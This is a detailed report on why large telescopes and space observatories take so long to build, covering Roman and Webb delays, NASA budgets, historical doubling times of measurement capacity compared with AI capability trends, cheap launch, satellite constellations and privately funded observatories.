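Large US telescopes usually start with a *decadal survey*, in which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine consult astronomers and rank the projects they most want. The 2010 survey ranked Roman, then called WFIRST, first among large space missions, but the ranking came with no money. The survey committee had assumed that the James Webb Space Telescope, the previous survey's first choice, would launch by the middle of the decade, but Webb was running late and over budget. According to *The Next Great Observatory* (2011), a hearing briefing from the House Committee on Science, Space, and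 Technology, Roman's development would probably have to wait until Webb launched.

The wait was a little shorter than that. William Russell of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described the later history at a House hearing. His testimony, *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (Russell, 2021), dates the start of formal planning to February 2016. In 2017 an independent panel concluded that NASA could not build the telescope with the money available. NASA removed one part of the main camera, which saved an estimated $50 million, and reclassified the second instrument, a *coronagraph*, as a technology demonstration. A coronagraph blocks a star's light so that astronomers can see planets beside it. Three consecutive presidential budget requests proposed cancelling the whole project, but Congress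 kept funding it.

Planning ended in February 2020, when NASA committed to a cost of $3.934 billion and a launch by October 2026. Auditors measure later overruns against such commitments, which are called baselines. Work on hardware had already begun under a contract NASA awarded in 2018 for the main camera's components.

According to NASA's *History of the Roman Mission*, another federal agency had already built and tested the Roman telescope for its own purposes, but engineers still did not finish the main mirror until September 2020. The unit that holds the camera's 18 infrared detectors was ready in May 2023. Engineers combined the main mirror with the telescope's nine other mirrors only in 2024, and the complete telescope assembly, the last major delivery, reached NASA in November of that year.

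From then on, much of the work had to happen in order. Technicians attached the telescope and instruments to a carrier, joined the carrier to the spacecraft in January 2025, and shook the combined unit to imitate a launch. In August they moved it into a chamber that reproduces the vacuum and temperatures of space. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual audit of the agency's largest projects, reports that in the chamber one of the 18 detectors could not transmit its data, and microscopic ice was building up on the detectors fast enough to threaten their calibration. Engineers reprogrammed the electronics to get around the first fault and drew up plans to warm the detectors in space to clear the ice. Technicians then joined the inner and outer parts of the observatory and tested the assembled observatory again with vibration and loud sound.

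Roman launched on 30 August 2026. PetaPixel's *NASA's New $4.3 Billion, 300MP Space Telescope Passed its First Tests* (2026) reports that the team let the telescope dry out for ten days with its detectors at −65 °C, then cooled them to −143 °C before switching them on. NASA (2026) announced on 22 October that the final phase of commissioning had begun, and it expects to release the first images by early 2027. The main mission will then last five years.

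| Stage of the Roman project | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for formal planning to start | 2010 to February 2016 | 5½ years |
| Planning and technology development | February 2016 to February 2020 | 4 years |
| Final design and manufacture | February 2020 to November 2024 | 4¾ years |
| Assembly, testing and transport | November 2024 to August 2026 | Just under 2 years |
| Commissioning | From August 2026 | 3 months |
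| Main survey | From about the end of 2026 | 5 years |

The stages were less distinct than the table shows, because engineers tested some parts while others were still in production, and astronomers refined the design while they waited. Still, the longest stage before launch was the period before NASA formally started the project.

Commissioning can take longer for telescopes on the ground. After releasing its first public images, Rubin's team needed a year to work on image sharpness, observing speed, telescope reliability and calibration accuracy before starting the survey.

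### Where Webb's years went

Webb is the standard example of a telescope that ran late. A 1997 study proposed launching it in 2007 for $500 million. The estimate rose to $1 billion by 2001, $2.5 billion by 2002, and $4.5 billion by 2005. NASA set its first formal baseline in 2009, at just under $5 billion with a launch in June 2014. In 2011 the agency moved the launch to October 2018 and raised the cost to $8.8 billion, almost nine times the 1999 projection, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012). Webb launched in December 2021, with the cost at about $9.7 billion.

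Webb was 90 months late against its 2009 baseline. Going by Russell's dates, the 2011 revision accounts for 52 of those months. Problems that emerged during spacecraft assembly added another 29, and further trouble in testing, the COVID-19 pandemic and faults with the launch rocket added the last nine.

An independent panel examined the project in 2010, before the 52-month revision, and blamed budgeting and management rather than technical performance. Managers had too little money in reserve, so when a problem arose they postponed other work to stay within the year's budget. Postponement raised the cost of that work and left even less in reserve for the following year. According to the House committee's briefing, the panel did not consider the money wasted, since the project had produced advanced hardware.

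NASA traced the 29 months to different causes, namely technical problems and poor workmanship. In an April 2018 test, hardware came loose from the cover of the sunshield, a five-layer screen the size of a tennis court that keeps the telescope cold. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) reports that NASA added five and a half months to the schedule for this problem alone. GAO also found that the longer schedule drove the rise in cost, so any method that saved time would probably have saved money.

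The 2010 panel found that Webb's baseline was itself unrealistic, so part of the 52-month delay was the difference between an optimistic launch date and a believable one. Better budgeting or management could not have recovered that part. The same caution applies to most figures for how late a project ran.

By December 2011, ten years before launch, workers had made, polished and coated all 18 segments of Webb's main mirror, and the scientific instruments were 90% complete. Engineers still had to build the final sunshield and finish designing the spacecraft's main body, but according to the House committee's briefing, assembly and testing were expected to take most of the remaining time and money. Even making the mirrors in a week would not have brought the launch much closer.

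### Ahead of schedule and on budget

After Roman's launch, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said in a NASA statement that the agency had delivered it "ahead of schedule and on budget". Whether that is right depends on which schedule and budget are used as the baseline.

Roman is usually compared with the plan NASA adopted in June 2021, which allowed $4.316 billion and a launch as late as May 2027. It launched about eight months before that deadline and within that budget. But NASA had revised the plan because of the pandemic, adding $382 million, or nearly 10%, to the original baseline of February 2020. Roman also launched before the original date of October 2026. An even earlier estimate, in GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the Management of Space Telescopes*, was a cost of $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion and a launch between 2024 and 2026.

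So NASA's schedule claim is true against both baselines, but its budget claim is true only against the revised one. Even against the original baseline, Roman's cost grew far less than Webb's, which rose 95% from its baseline. The Space Review's *Flagships on a budget* (2026) quotes the deputy project manager, Jackie Townsend, who credits an early cap on costs and a funding plan that supplied more of the money in the early years. This is the project's own account, but it fits what the 2010 panel said had gone wrong with Webb.

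Roman was also easier to build than Webb, because it started with an existing telescope and its mirror did not have to unfold in space. More mature technology does not seem to explain the difference between the two projects. GAO advises projects to test prototypes of every critical technology in space-like conditions before the preliminary design review. The Webb project had done this for all nine technologies GAO tracked, while the Roman project had done it for only four of nine.

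A project can stay on schedule and still take many years. In the year before GAO's 2026 audit, only two of NASA's 18 major projects in development reported delays, totaling two months. Astronomers waited 16 years for the Roman Space Telescope even though it met its schedule.

### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

Congress sets NASA's budget every year, so a project that takes ten years to build has to win political support for its funding about ten times. Webb nearly lost its funding in 2011. That July, a House subcommittee approved a bill that gave it nothing, partly to set an example for other projects. The Senate's version provided $530 million, and Congress passed roughly that amount in November.

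The White House's budget request for 2026 proposed canceling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects and cutting science funding deeply. Congress rejected most of these proposals, and the spending bill it passed in January 2026 kept NASA's funding generally stable. An exemption let Roman's engineers keep working through the 2025 government shutdown.

Some of the damage was harder to reverse. NASA had already lost about 4,000 staff in 2025, nearly 22% of its civil servants, and teams on 25 of the 36 major projects told GAO that the losses had affected them. In February 2026 the agency said it would start hiring again. It also began closing its programme to bring rock samples back from Mars, which the White House called unaffordable, before it had finished assessing the options. NASA had estimated that a redesign based on existing technology could return the samples as early as 2035, five years sooner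 than its previous plan.

The 2027 budget request again proposed cutting NASA's overall funding by more than 20% and its science programmes by nearly half. It would give only $5 million to the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a telescope planned to photograph Earth-sized planets around other stars with a mirror six to eight metres across. In July 2026 GAO still listed the request as a source of uncertainty about whether NASA could hire the people it needed.

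For 2026, the White House asked for $3.3 million for the Habitable Worlds telescope, and Congress provided $150 million. The 2020 decadal survey estimated that the telescope would cost $11 billion and recommended first spending another $3 billion to $5 billion to develop technology for large missions. NASA expects to launch the telescope in the early 2040s at the earliest. A cut from $150 million to $5 million would disrupt early technology development, the stage when extra money could do the most to bring the launch forward.

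### What AI, factories or money could shorten

The records of these projects show what kinds of work took up the time, and some of that work looks well suited to AI. None of the projects tested AI-led engineering, though, because people settled the designs before AI systems could do much of the work.

The clearest case for using AI is in design and analysis. On SPHEREx, a smaller NASA space telescope, an analysis showed that the mirrors would break off their mounts. Engineers had to redesign and retest the support structure, which contributed to delaying a major design review. An AI system that checked thousands of possible designs might have caught the mistake at the start. AI could also have helped to write the new code that Roman's faulty detector link needed. The estimate for the Mars samples suggests that avoiding new designs altogether can save years, although NASA never tested this.

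Automated manufacture would help most where parts arrive late. NASA's MUSE spacecraft, which will study the Sun, had to wait for hardware because a supplier served another customer first. The contractor planned seven-day working weeks to catch up, but project officials told GAO that these would not make up for the late hardware. Spare factory capacity could supply the missing parts. The gain might be smaller for mirrors, as Webb's experience suggests.

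Testing is harder to shorten. Engineers cannot test a complete observatory until they have assembled it, and they found Roman's detector fault only after switching on the instruments in the vacuum chamber. Simulations could predict more of these faults, and automated equipment could run tests overnight. NASA tests so thoroughly because Webb and Roman operate about a million miles from Earth, where astronauts cannot repair them as they repaired Hubble. If a replacement were cheap, engineers might accept more risk and test less.

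Physics sets a minimum duration for some steps. Materials need time to release moisture, detectors have to cool, and the flight to Roman's final orbit takes about three months. For a space telescope, these steps add up to months out of a lead time of 15 years or more, so physics is a minor reason construction takes so long.

By a rough estimate from Roman's dates, AI that halved the time spent on planning, final design and manufacture would have saved about four and a half years. Starting formal planning straight after the 2010 survey could have saved as much as five and a half years, without any improvement in technology. That second figure is generous, because some of the preparation would still have been necessary.

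The two savings are also connected. Roman waited largely because Webb had used up so much of the budget. After the 2011 revision, NASA had to find another $1.4 billion for Webb, about half of it from the agency's science divisions, and in Russell's words it had to "mortgage future high priority missions". If AI and robots made telescopes much cheaper, more projects could go ahead at once and each would wait less time for funding. Cheaper engineering might therefore shorten the lead time by more than the engineering hours it saves, as long as governments did not cut the budget in response.

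Building smaller missions is another way to shorten the wait for new observatories. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center proposed four telescopes costing $1 billion to $2 billion each, and calculated that together they could at least partly address more than 80% of the questions in the 2020 decadal survey. NASA has not formally backed the plan, and its supporters do not want it to replace Habitable Worlds. A small telescope can quickly provide observations at a neglected wavelength, but it cannot pick out an Earth-sized planet beside a star.

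Once a telescope is working, its observing programme can need more time than any stage of construction. Rubin will return to each point in the sky about 800 times in ten years. UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) explains that the survey has to last that long because some cosmic processes are slow, rare or unpredictable. A second Rubin would help with the rare events, but it would not shorten the time needed to observe slow ones, such as a star dimming over ten years.

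## How fast measurement capacity has grown

A long lead time would matter less if each new instrument were vastly better than the last. Astronomers and weather forecasters have records of their instruments' capabilities going back decades, and records of telescope size go back four centuries. Based on these records, measurement capacity took between about one year and about fifty to double, depending on what one counts.

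### From mirrors to planets

Telescopes have grown slowly. Galileo's telescope of 1609 was 37 mm wide, according to *The Era of Extremely Large Optical Telescopes* (2026), and the first 10-metre Keck telescope began observing in 1993. That is eight doublings of diameter in 384 years, or one every 48 years. Racine (2003), in *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture*, compiled the sizes of 177 telescopes and found the same 48-year doubling time for the largest reflecting telescopes of the past three centuries. Collecting area grows with the square of the diameter, so it doubled every 24 years.

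The world's total collecting area grew faster, because countries built more large telescopes. In 2002 ING, which runs telescopes on La Palma, calculated a doubling time of about eight years, but its data included a 30-metre telescope in 2010 and a 100-metre one in 2020, and nobody has built either. *The Future of Extragalactic Research*, from about 1999, implies a similar rate, with a hundredfold gain since the 5-metre Hale telescope of 1948. That gain looks too large, because it comes from a dozen or so telescopes of 5 to 10 metres, and even twelve 10-metre mirrors collect only 48 times as much light as Hale's. A 48-fold gain would put the doubling time at about nine years.

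Cameras improved much faster for a while. Schlegel (2012), in *LSST is Not "Big Data"*, found that the number of pixels in telescope cameras doubled every two years between 1985 and 2010, the same rate as the number of transistors on a computer chip. The largest camera he counted had 1.4 billion pixels. If the trend had continued, a camera finished in 2025 would have had about 250 billion, but the Rubin Observatory's camera has 3.2 billion.

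The growth of astronomical archives may have slowed too. In early 2005, according to *Virtual Observatory*, astronomers gathered about one terabyte a day, and their data were doubling every 18 months. *Web Services for the Virtual Observatory* put the doubling time at about a year. Even at the slower rate, astronomers would now be gathering about 20,000 terabytes a day. NASA expects 1.4 terabytes a day from the Roman telescope, and Tyson (2010), in *Optical Synoptic Telescopes*, expected 30 a night from the Rubin Observatory. The earlier trend can therefore have continued only if radio telescopes produce nearly all the rest.

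Growth has slowed most clearly in the number of known planets around other stars. Mamajek (2016), in *Cumulative Number of Exoplanets Discoveries Versus Time*, calculated a doubling time of 27 months and, in what he called a wild extrapolation, projected a million planets by about 2034. His formula gives roughly 70,000 for September 2025. *The NASA Exoplanet Archive Hits 6,000 Planets* (Cowing, 2025) reported an actual count of 6,000 that month, up from 5,000 in March 2022. *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program* (2025) still calls the rise exponential, but at the recent percentage growth rate the next doubling would take about 13 years.

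Weather forecasters have a steadier record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather consistently by running one system over decades of observations. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *Global reanalysis* that ERA5 uses about 0.75 million observations a day for 1979 and about 24 million for the end of 2018. This is a 32-fold increase, or five doublings in 40 years. Most of the observations come from satellites.

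The table adds two series on sensitivity, meaning how faint a signal an instrument can detect. *The History of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA)* (Ekers, 2012) reports that radio telescopes became 100,000 times more sensitive after 1940, doubling every three years. An increase of that size takes 50 years at that rate, so the figures fit an end date of 1990, when Ekers first made the argument, better than 2012. *The Square Kilometer Array Interferometer* reports that sensitivity rose faster, by at least a millionfold by 1980, and then levelled off until 1995. *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* (2016) reports a millionfold gain in X-ray astronomy in three decades.

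| What doubled | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the largest reflecting telescopes | About 1700–2000 | 48 years | Racine |
| Collecting area of the same telescopes | About 1700–2000 | 24 years (computed) | Racine |
| Total collecting area on the ground | Up to 2002 | 8 years, including unbuilt telescopes | ING |
| Pixels in the largest cameras | 1985–2010 | 2 years | Schlegel |
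| Pixels in the largest cameras | 2010–2025 | 13 years (computed) | Schlegel; Tyson |
| Radio sensitivity | 1940 to about 1990 | 3 years | Ekers |
| Radio sensitivity | 1940–1980 | 2 years (computed) | *The Square Kilometer Array Interferometer* |
| X-ray sensitivity | 1970–1999 | 1.5 years (computed) | *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* |
| Volume of astronomical data | Early 2000s | 1.5 years | *Virtual Observatory* |
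| Known exoplanets | Up to 2016 | 2.3 years | Mamajek |
| Known exoplanets | 2022–2025 | 13 years (computed) | Cowing |
| Daily observations used in ERA5 | 1979–2018 | 8 years (computed) | Hersbach and colleagues |

### Why the series disagree

Data volume is the easiest thing to increase. If engineers divide each pixel of a camera into four, the camera records four times as much data from the same light. Schlegel imagined a perfect detector for Rubin's telescope that logged the position, energy and arrival time of every photon. It would produce 550 petabytes a night, and most of the photons would come from the glow of the Earth's atmosphere.

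Sensitivity usually grows more slowly than data volume because of the square-root rule. *Studying pulsars with the SKA and other new facilities* reports that radio astronomy receivers now take in a band of frequencies about 500 times as wide as the earliest ones did. This produces far more data to process but improves sensitivity only 20 to 25 times. X-ray astronomy is an exception. Its sensitivity grew about as fast as its archives, but it started from small exploratory instruments and had a lot of room to improve.

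Independent information is even harder to increase. Tyson found that the number of galaxies a survey could measure to a given quality in a given time grew about as fast as computing power. If that number doubles every two years, the random error of an average over the galaxies halves only every four years. Larger mirrors alone doubled the signal-to-noise ratio for a single faint star under a glowing sky only every 48 years.

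Weather observations overlap too. ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. ECMWF judges an instrument by how much it improves forecasts, not by how much data it produces. Some of the growth in the number of observations used comes from better software. At the end of 2018, ERA5 used about five times as many observations as its predecessor, which could not handle data from the newest satellite instruments.

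Progress was also less even than a smooth doubling time suggests. *Web Services for the Virtual Observatory* points out that a finished instrument has a fixed detector and produces data at a constant rate, so exponential growth depends on a continual supply of new and better instruments. *A Thousand Earths* (2019) describes telescope growth as slow stretches and pauses, broken by jumps when engineers adopted a new technology. By Racine's figures, seventeenth-century lens telescopes doubled in width every 25 years until they became too long to handle. Makers then switched to a better kind of lens. Telescopes with the new lens were at first only a quarter as wide, but they grew for more than a century before reaching their limit in 1897.

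New detectors can quickly lead to discoveries. Tyson recalls that the first small survey with a CCD, the silicon chip that replaced photographic plates, immediately revealed a population of faint blue galaxies. The number of known exoplanets jumped with the Kepler space telescope, which had found most of those known in 2019, according to *Exoplanet Vision 2050* (2019). The Roman space telescope may bring the next jump. *The Wide Field Infrared Survey Telescope* (Akeson, Armus and colleagues, 2019) cites a forecast of about 70,000 planets that pass in front of their stars, more than ten times the number of planets known today, though astronomers will have to confirm them.

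### Roman and Hubble

The Roman Space Telescope's mirror is the same size as Hubble's, but NASA says Roman will survey the sky a thousand times faster. In *Flash Talk*, McEnery, the mission's senior project scientist, says Roman will survey in a month what would take Hubble a century. Most of the difference comes from the wider field of view of Roman's camera.

Akeson and colleagues, who described the telescope while NASA was still designing it, worked out how long Roman would need to repeat several large Hubble surveys. One of them, PHAT, mapped half a square degree of the Andromeda galaxy. Hubble needed 414 pointings for the infrared images, and Roman would need two, so the wider field makes it 207 times faster. Hubble also spent about 5,700 seconds on each pointing, a full orbit of the Earth, while Roman would spend about 800. That is another factor of seven, and

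207 × 7.1 ≈ 1,475.

The factor of seven comes largely from time that Hubble loses. Hubble circles close to the Earth, which blocks its view for part of every orbit. Roman can observe nearly all the time from a million miles away, according to The Planetary Society's *An insider's look at the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope*. Roman also needs only 39 seconds to shift by the short side of its field of view and settle, according to NASA's *Scientific Observatory Details*. With the 140-second exposures that Akeson and colleagues describe, it would spend about 78% of its time collecting light, ignoring other delays. A 90-degree turn takes half an hour, so the surveys mostly move in short steps.

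The advantage shrinks when exposures are long. For a deeper Hubble survey called COSMOS, Akeson and colleagues calculate that Roman would be 125 times faster. Roman's field of view is about 90 times that of the Hubble camera used for COSMOS, a different one from before, so everything else contributes only a factor of 1.4. A telescope loses little time to pointing during a long exposure, and Roman's and Hubble's mirrors are the same size, so they collect light from a galaxy at about the same rate. An astronomer studying one very faint galaxy would therefore gain little from Roman's thousandfold speed.

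NASA also expects Roman to image more than 50 times as much sky in five years as Hubble did in 30. That is about 300 times as much per year, not 1,000, presumably because Roman will image some fields repeatedly to catch things that change.

Better detectors made Roman's large camera possible. The 2010 plan used 36 detectors of about 4 million pixels each. During the long wait for funding, detectors with about 16 million pixels became available. Engineers settled on 18 of these, which gave the camera twice as many pixels in total.

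### Set beside AI's doubling time

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, which requires success 80% of the time. At their fastest, camera pixel counts took two years to double, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in that time.

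The two kinds of series measure different things. A mirror with twice the area collects twice as many photons, but a model that can handle tasks twice as long does not produce twice as many results. It might finish a project the older model never could, or make no difference because both could do the work. Exponential progress in telescopes can also look like a straight line, because astronomers often rate them by the faintest magnitude they can reach, and a hundredfold gain in sensitivity is a step of five magnitudes.

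Once a company has trained a better model, it can run thousands of copies on computers it already owns, while a better telescope adds only its own observing time. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its series no longer shows clearly how fast the best models are improving. The comparison still supports the limited conclusion that the ability to analyze data has recently improved much faster than the ability to collect it. In the weak-link model, that makes the growth of measurement more important.

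### Money, electronics or ideas

Whether AI could speed up this growth depends on what drove it. In radio astronomy, most of the growth came from better electronics. *Studying pulsars with the SKA and other new facilities* calculates that quieter receivers alone would make Grote Reber's pioneering telescope 250 times more sensitive. Adding wider frequency bands would raise the gain to more than 5,000 times without a larger dish. The 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia, which opened in the early 1960s, became 400 times more sensitive with the same dish. Similarly, Tyson notes that in optical surveys the total collecting area of telescopes stayed comparatively constant while the number of galaxies measured rose exponentially.

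Astronomers can't repeat much of this growth. Radio receivers now add so little noise that the remaining gains are small, and optical detectors are already close to their maximum efficiency. AI might still help make large detectors cheaper.

Money explains more of the growth in mirrors. *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (2026) reports that the price of telescopes with single-piece mirrors rose as diameter to the power 2.5. At that rate, doubling the diameter every 48 years means spending about 3.7% more each year on the largest telescope, which is roughly what a growing economy might afford. Racine also found that telescopes just below record size grew faster after 1950, probably because countries began to pool their money. The cost of leading X-ray missions rose faster, about twentyfold in 30 years after adjusting for inflation,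 and *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* calls such growth unsustainable. *Next-generation Astronomy* (2010) suggests that telescopes may be approaching the largest size that nations will pay for, and that further progress will need new designs.

New designs can make large telescopes cheaper than the old rule predicts for their size. The Keck telescopes used many small, computer-controlled mirror segments in place of one large mirror, and the Extremely Large Telescope uses the same method for a 39-metre mirror. Based on the cost figures in *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy*, it will cost about six times as much as one Keck telescope, while the old rule predicts 31 times. Other designs save less. The 25-metre Giant Magellan Telescope, for example, costs about nine times as much as one Keck, while the rule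 predicts ten times.

If the Extremely Large Telescope opens in 2029 as planned, it will be the size that Racine's trend predicts for the 2090s. One good idea may have put astronomers nearly 70 years ahead of the trend, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will supply better designs. But Keck had shown that the idea worked by 1993, and the telescope that takes full advantage of it will have taken another 36 years to open.

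## Cheap launch and mass-produced satellites

Large mirrors have become cheaper only slowly, but the price of reaching orbit has fallen by more than 90% in about two decades. Orbital Radar's *How Much Does It Cost to Launch a Rocket?* gives about $54,000 per kilogram for the space shuttle and about $3,000 for a reused Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. An inflation-adjusted series, Our World in Data's *Cost of space launches to low Earth orbit* (2025), stops in 2019, so recent prices come mostly from price lists and from SpaceX. Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, for example, takes its figures from the prospectus that SpaceX filed in 2026.

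| Rocket | Price per kilogram to low Earth orbit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | $54,000 | Orbital Radar |
| NASA's historical average | $18,500 | Contrary Research |
| Falcon 9, place on a shared flight | From $6,000 | Orbital Radar |
| Falcon 9, whole rocket | $2,700–3,000 | Both |
| Falcon Heavy | $1,400 | Contrary Research |
| Starship, if SpaceX cuts the historical average by 99% | $185 | Computed from Contrary Research |

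Shared flights matter most to small projects. At $6,000 per kilogram, the owner of a 50-kilogram satellite can reach orbit for about $300,000.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could lower prices again if the company learns to reuse both stages. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. Universe Today's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* reports that one engine on each stage shut down early and that SpaceX cut the ten-hour mission to about three hours. A second orbital flight on 13 November released 26 more satellites. According to UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*, the first stage, which SpaceX had planned to recover and reuse, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The low price is still a forecast because SpaceX has yet to recover a first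 stage of the current version.

### Six per cent of Roman's budget

Even free launches would not make a large telescope much cheaper. NASA agreed to pay about $255 million to launch the Roman Space Telescope on a Falcon Heavy, out of a total cost of $4.3 billion. The launch share is therefore

$255 million / $4,300 million ≈ 6%.

If launches cost nothing, the money for 16 such telescopes would pay for 17.

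Roman weighs about 4,200 kilograms, according to SpaceNews. NASA therefore paid roughly $61,000 per kilogram, over 40 times the Falcon Heavy price in the table, but it needed a whole rocket, a much more distant orbit and other services in the contract. New Space Economy warns that dollars per kilogram is only a rough guide, because schedule, volume and destination can matter as much as mass.

People who expect more from cheap launch reply that rockets also affect the other 94% of the cost. Webb's 6.5-metre mirror was too wide for its rocket, so engineers had to design a mirror and a sunshield that folded for launch and opened in space, and test all the moving parts. Starship is nine metres across, so a mirror the size of Webb's could fly in one piece. If spacecraft could be heavier, engineers could also use thicker, stiffer structures instead of expensive lightweight ones, and add shielding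 so that ordinary electronics survive radiation.

This is plausible, but nobody has yet built a large telescope this way. *The Lazuli Space Observatory* (Roy, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a privately funded plan for a 6.5-metre telescope that would fly on a high-capacity rocket. Even with such a rocket, the team found the telescope infeasible within their limits on time, risk and money, and in late 2024 they switched to a 3-metre design. Starship had not reached orbit by then, so a team starting today might decide differently.

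Mass production is the other source of savings. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 15%, the thousandth satellite costs about a fifth as much as the first, but the second copy of a telescope costs only 15% less than the original. Cheap launch therefore most helps sciences that can use hundreds of identical instruments.

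### What constellations have changed

Earth observation is a science limited by its instruments. Landsat, the American programme that has photographed the land since 1972, uses satellites weighing more than two tonnes. The company Planet uses satellites called Doves, which weigh about five kilograms each. In 2017 it launched 88 of them on one Indian rocket, and later that year it began photographing nearly all of the Earth's land every day.

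| System | Satellites | Resolution | Typical time between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 2 | 30 m | 8 days |
| Sentinel-2 (European Union) | 2 | 10 m | 5 days |
| Planet's Doves | More than 100 | 3–4 m | About 1 day |
| ICEYE (radar) | More than 50 launched by 2025 | 25 cm in the sharpest mode | Hours, at chosen sites |

Frequent images matter most for things that change quickly or are often under cloud. If a place is clear one day in five, a satellite that passes every eight days gets a clear view about every 40 days on average, while one that passes daily gets a clear view about every five. Radar avoids this problem because it illuminates the ground with waves that pass through cloud. The Finnish company ICEYE showed that a radar satellite could weigh under 100 kilograms, and researchers can now map a flood while the water is still rising.

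Small satellites can also measure the air by *radio occultation*. A receiver in low orbit tracks a navigation satellite, such as one of the GPS satellites, as it sets behind the Earth. The signal passes through deeper and deeper layers of air, which slow it and bend it by up to about one degree. From the changing frequency of the signal, analysts calculate the bending at each height, and from that the air's refractivity N, a measure of how much it slows radio waves:

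N = 77.6 × P/T + 373,000 × e/T²,

where P is the air pressure and e the pressure of water vapour, both in hectopascals, and T is the temperature in kelvins. High in the atmosphere there is almost no water vapour, so the second term vanishes. Pressure depends on the weight of the air above, which analysts can work out from the refractivity at greater heights, and this leaves temperature as the only unknown. Nearer the ground, one measurement has to account for both temperature and humidity, so analysts need an estimate of one to find the other.

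The technique distinguishes layers a few hundred metres thick, but it averages over a couple of hundred kilometres horizontally. The receiver fits on a shoebox-sized satellite, and the company Spire sells such measurements to weather agencies, which value them highly for forecasting. For this technique, more satellites do mean more measurement capacity, because twice as many receivers produce about twice as many profiles, mostly in different places.

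### What numbers cannot replace

A hundred small cameras see no finer detail than one of them does. The smallest angle a telescope can distinguish is about

θ = 1.22 × λ / D,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D the diameter of the mirror or lens. A Dove has a telescope about 9 centimetres wide and flies about 475 kilometres up. In green light, the formula gives a smallest detail on the ground of about 3.5 metres. To see details of 30 centimetres from the same height, Planet would need a telescope slightly over a metre wide, however many Doves it launched.

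The same limit rules out swarms of cheap telescopes for the hardest task in planet-hunting, which is separating an Earth-like planet from its star. A planet like the Earth, orbiting a star like the Sun 33 light-years away, appears at most 0.1 arcseconds from its star. A hundred 0.6-metre mirrors collect as much light as one 6-metre mirror. But in green light the large mirror can separate objects 0.02 arcseconds apart, while each small one needs 0.2 arcseconds. Each small telescope would record the star and planet as a single blur, and adding the images together would not separate them.

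The small mirrors could match the large one, or even beat it, if engineers combined their light *coherently*, so that the waves from all the mirrors met in step. For green light, this means controlling the distances the waves travel to about 25 billionths of a metre, which is extremely hard between separate spacecraft. It is much easier for radio astronomers, because a 21-centimetre wave allows errors of about a centimetre and computers can record the waves and combine them afterwards. Radar satellites use a related method, combining echoes from successive points on their orbit to imitate a much longer antenna.

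Caltech plans to build a radio telescope on this principle in Nevada. The Deep Synoptic Array will have 1,650 dishes, each about 6 metres wide, spread over roughly 20 by 16 kilometres. Together they will have the collecting area of a single dish 250 metres wide, but their images will be about 80 times sharper than that dish's, because sharpness depends on how far apart the outermost dishes are.

Adding satellites also doesn't correct a calibration error they all share. Climate scientists want to know how much more energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun than it returns to space. The difference is roughly 1 watt per square metre, out of about 340 that arrive. Suppose 200 identical satellites each have a random error of 5 watts per square metre and all share a calibration error of 1%, or 3.4 watts. Averaging their measurements shrinks the random error to 5/√200, or about 0.35 watts, but leaves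 the shared error at 3.4 watts, more than three times the difference scientists want to measure.

Long records are also vulnerable to drift, because a sensor that slowly darkens can make the Earth appear to change. To guard against this, scientists run each new instrument alongside the old one before the old one fails, and check small satellites against large, carefully calibrated ones such as Landsat. Constellations therefore make the expensive reference satellites more useful but don't replace them. Radio occultation is less prone to drift because it relies on measurements of time, and atomic clocks stay accurate for decades.

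### The privately funded observatories

In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced a space telescope and three ground-based arrays. Astronomy's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* (2026) reports that the organisation wants all four to be doing science by 2029. The space telescope, Lazuli, will have a mirror about 3.1 metres wide, with 70% more collecting area than Hubble's. Its instruments include a coronagraph. Roy and colleagues want the telescope to turn towards a new explosion within four hours of an alert.

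The arrays on the ground use many small, cheap units. The Argus Array will combine more than 1,000 telescopes to photograph a large part of the northern sky as often as once a second, according to Schmidt Sciences' *The Sky That Never Blinks*. MOTHRA, a separate private project in Chile, will use 1,140 telephoto camera lenses to look for faint gas between galaxies. Dragonfly FRO (2026), which is building it, says the lenses will be equivalent to a single lens 4.7 metres wide, which is true of the light they collect. Each lens is only about 14 centimetres wide, which limits the detail it can resolve, but MOTHRA loses little because the atmosphere blurs images from the ground anyway and the gas is spread over large patches of sky.

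| Observatory | Promise | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lazuli | Launch in 2029 | Preliminary design review complete, telescope in production (June 2026) |
| Argus Array | Science by 2029 | Under construction, first components due in late 2026 |
| Deep Synoptic Array | Completion in 2029 | Final design review complete |
| MOTHRA | Full operation by the end of 2026 | Under construction since spring 2025 |

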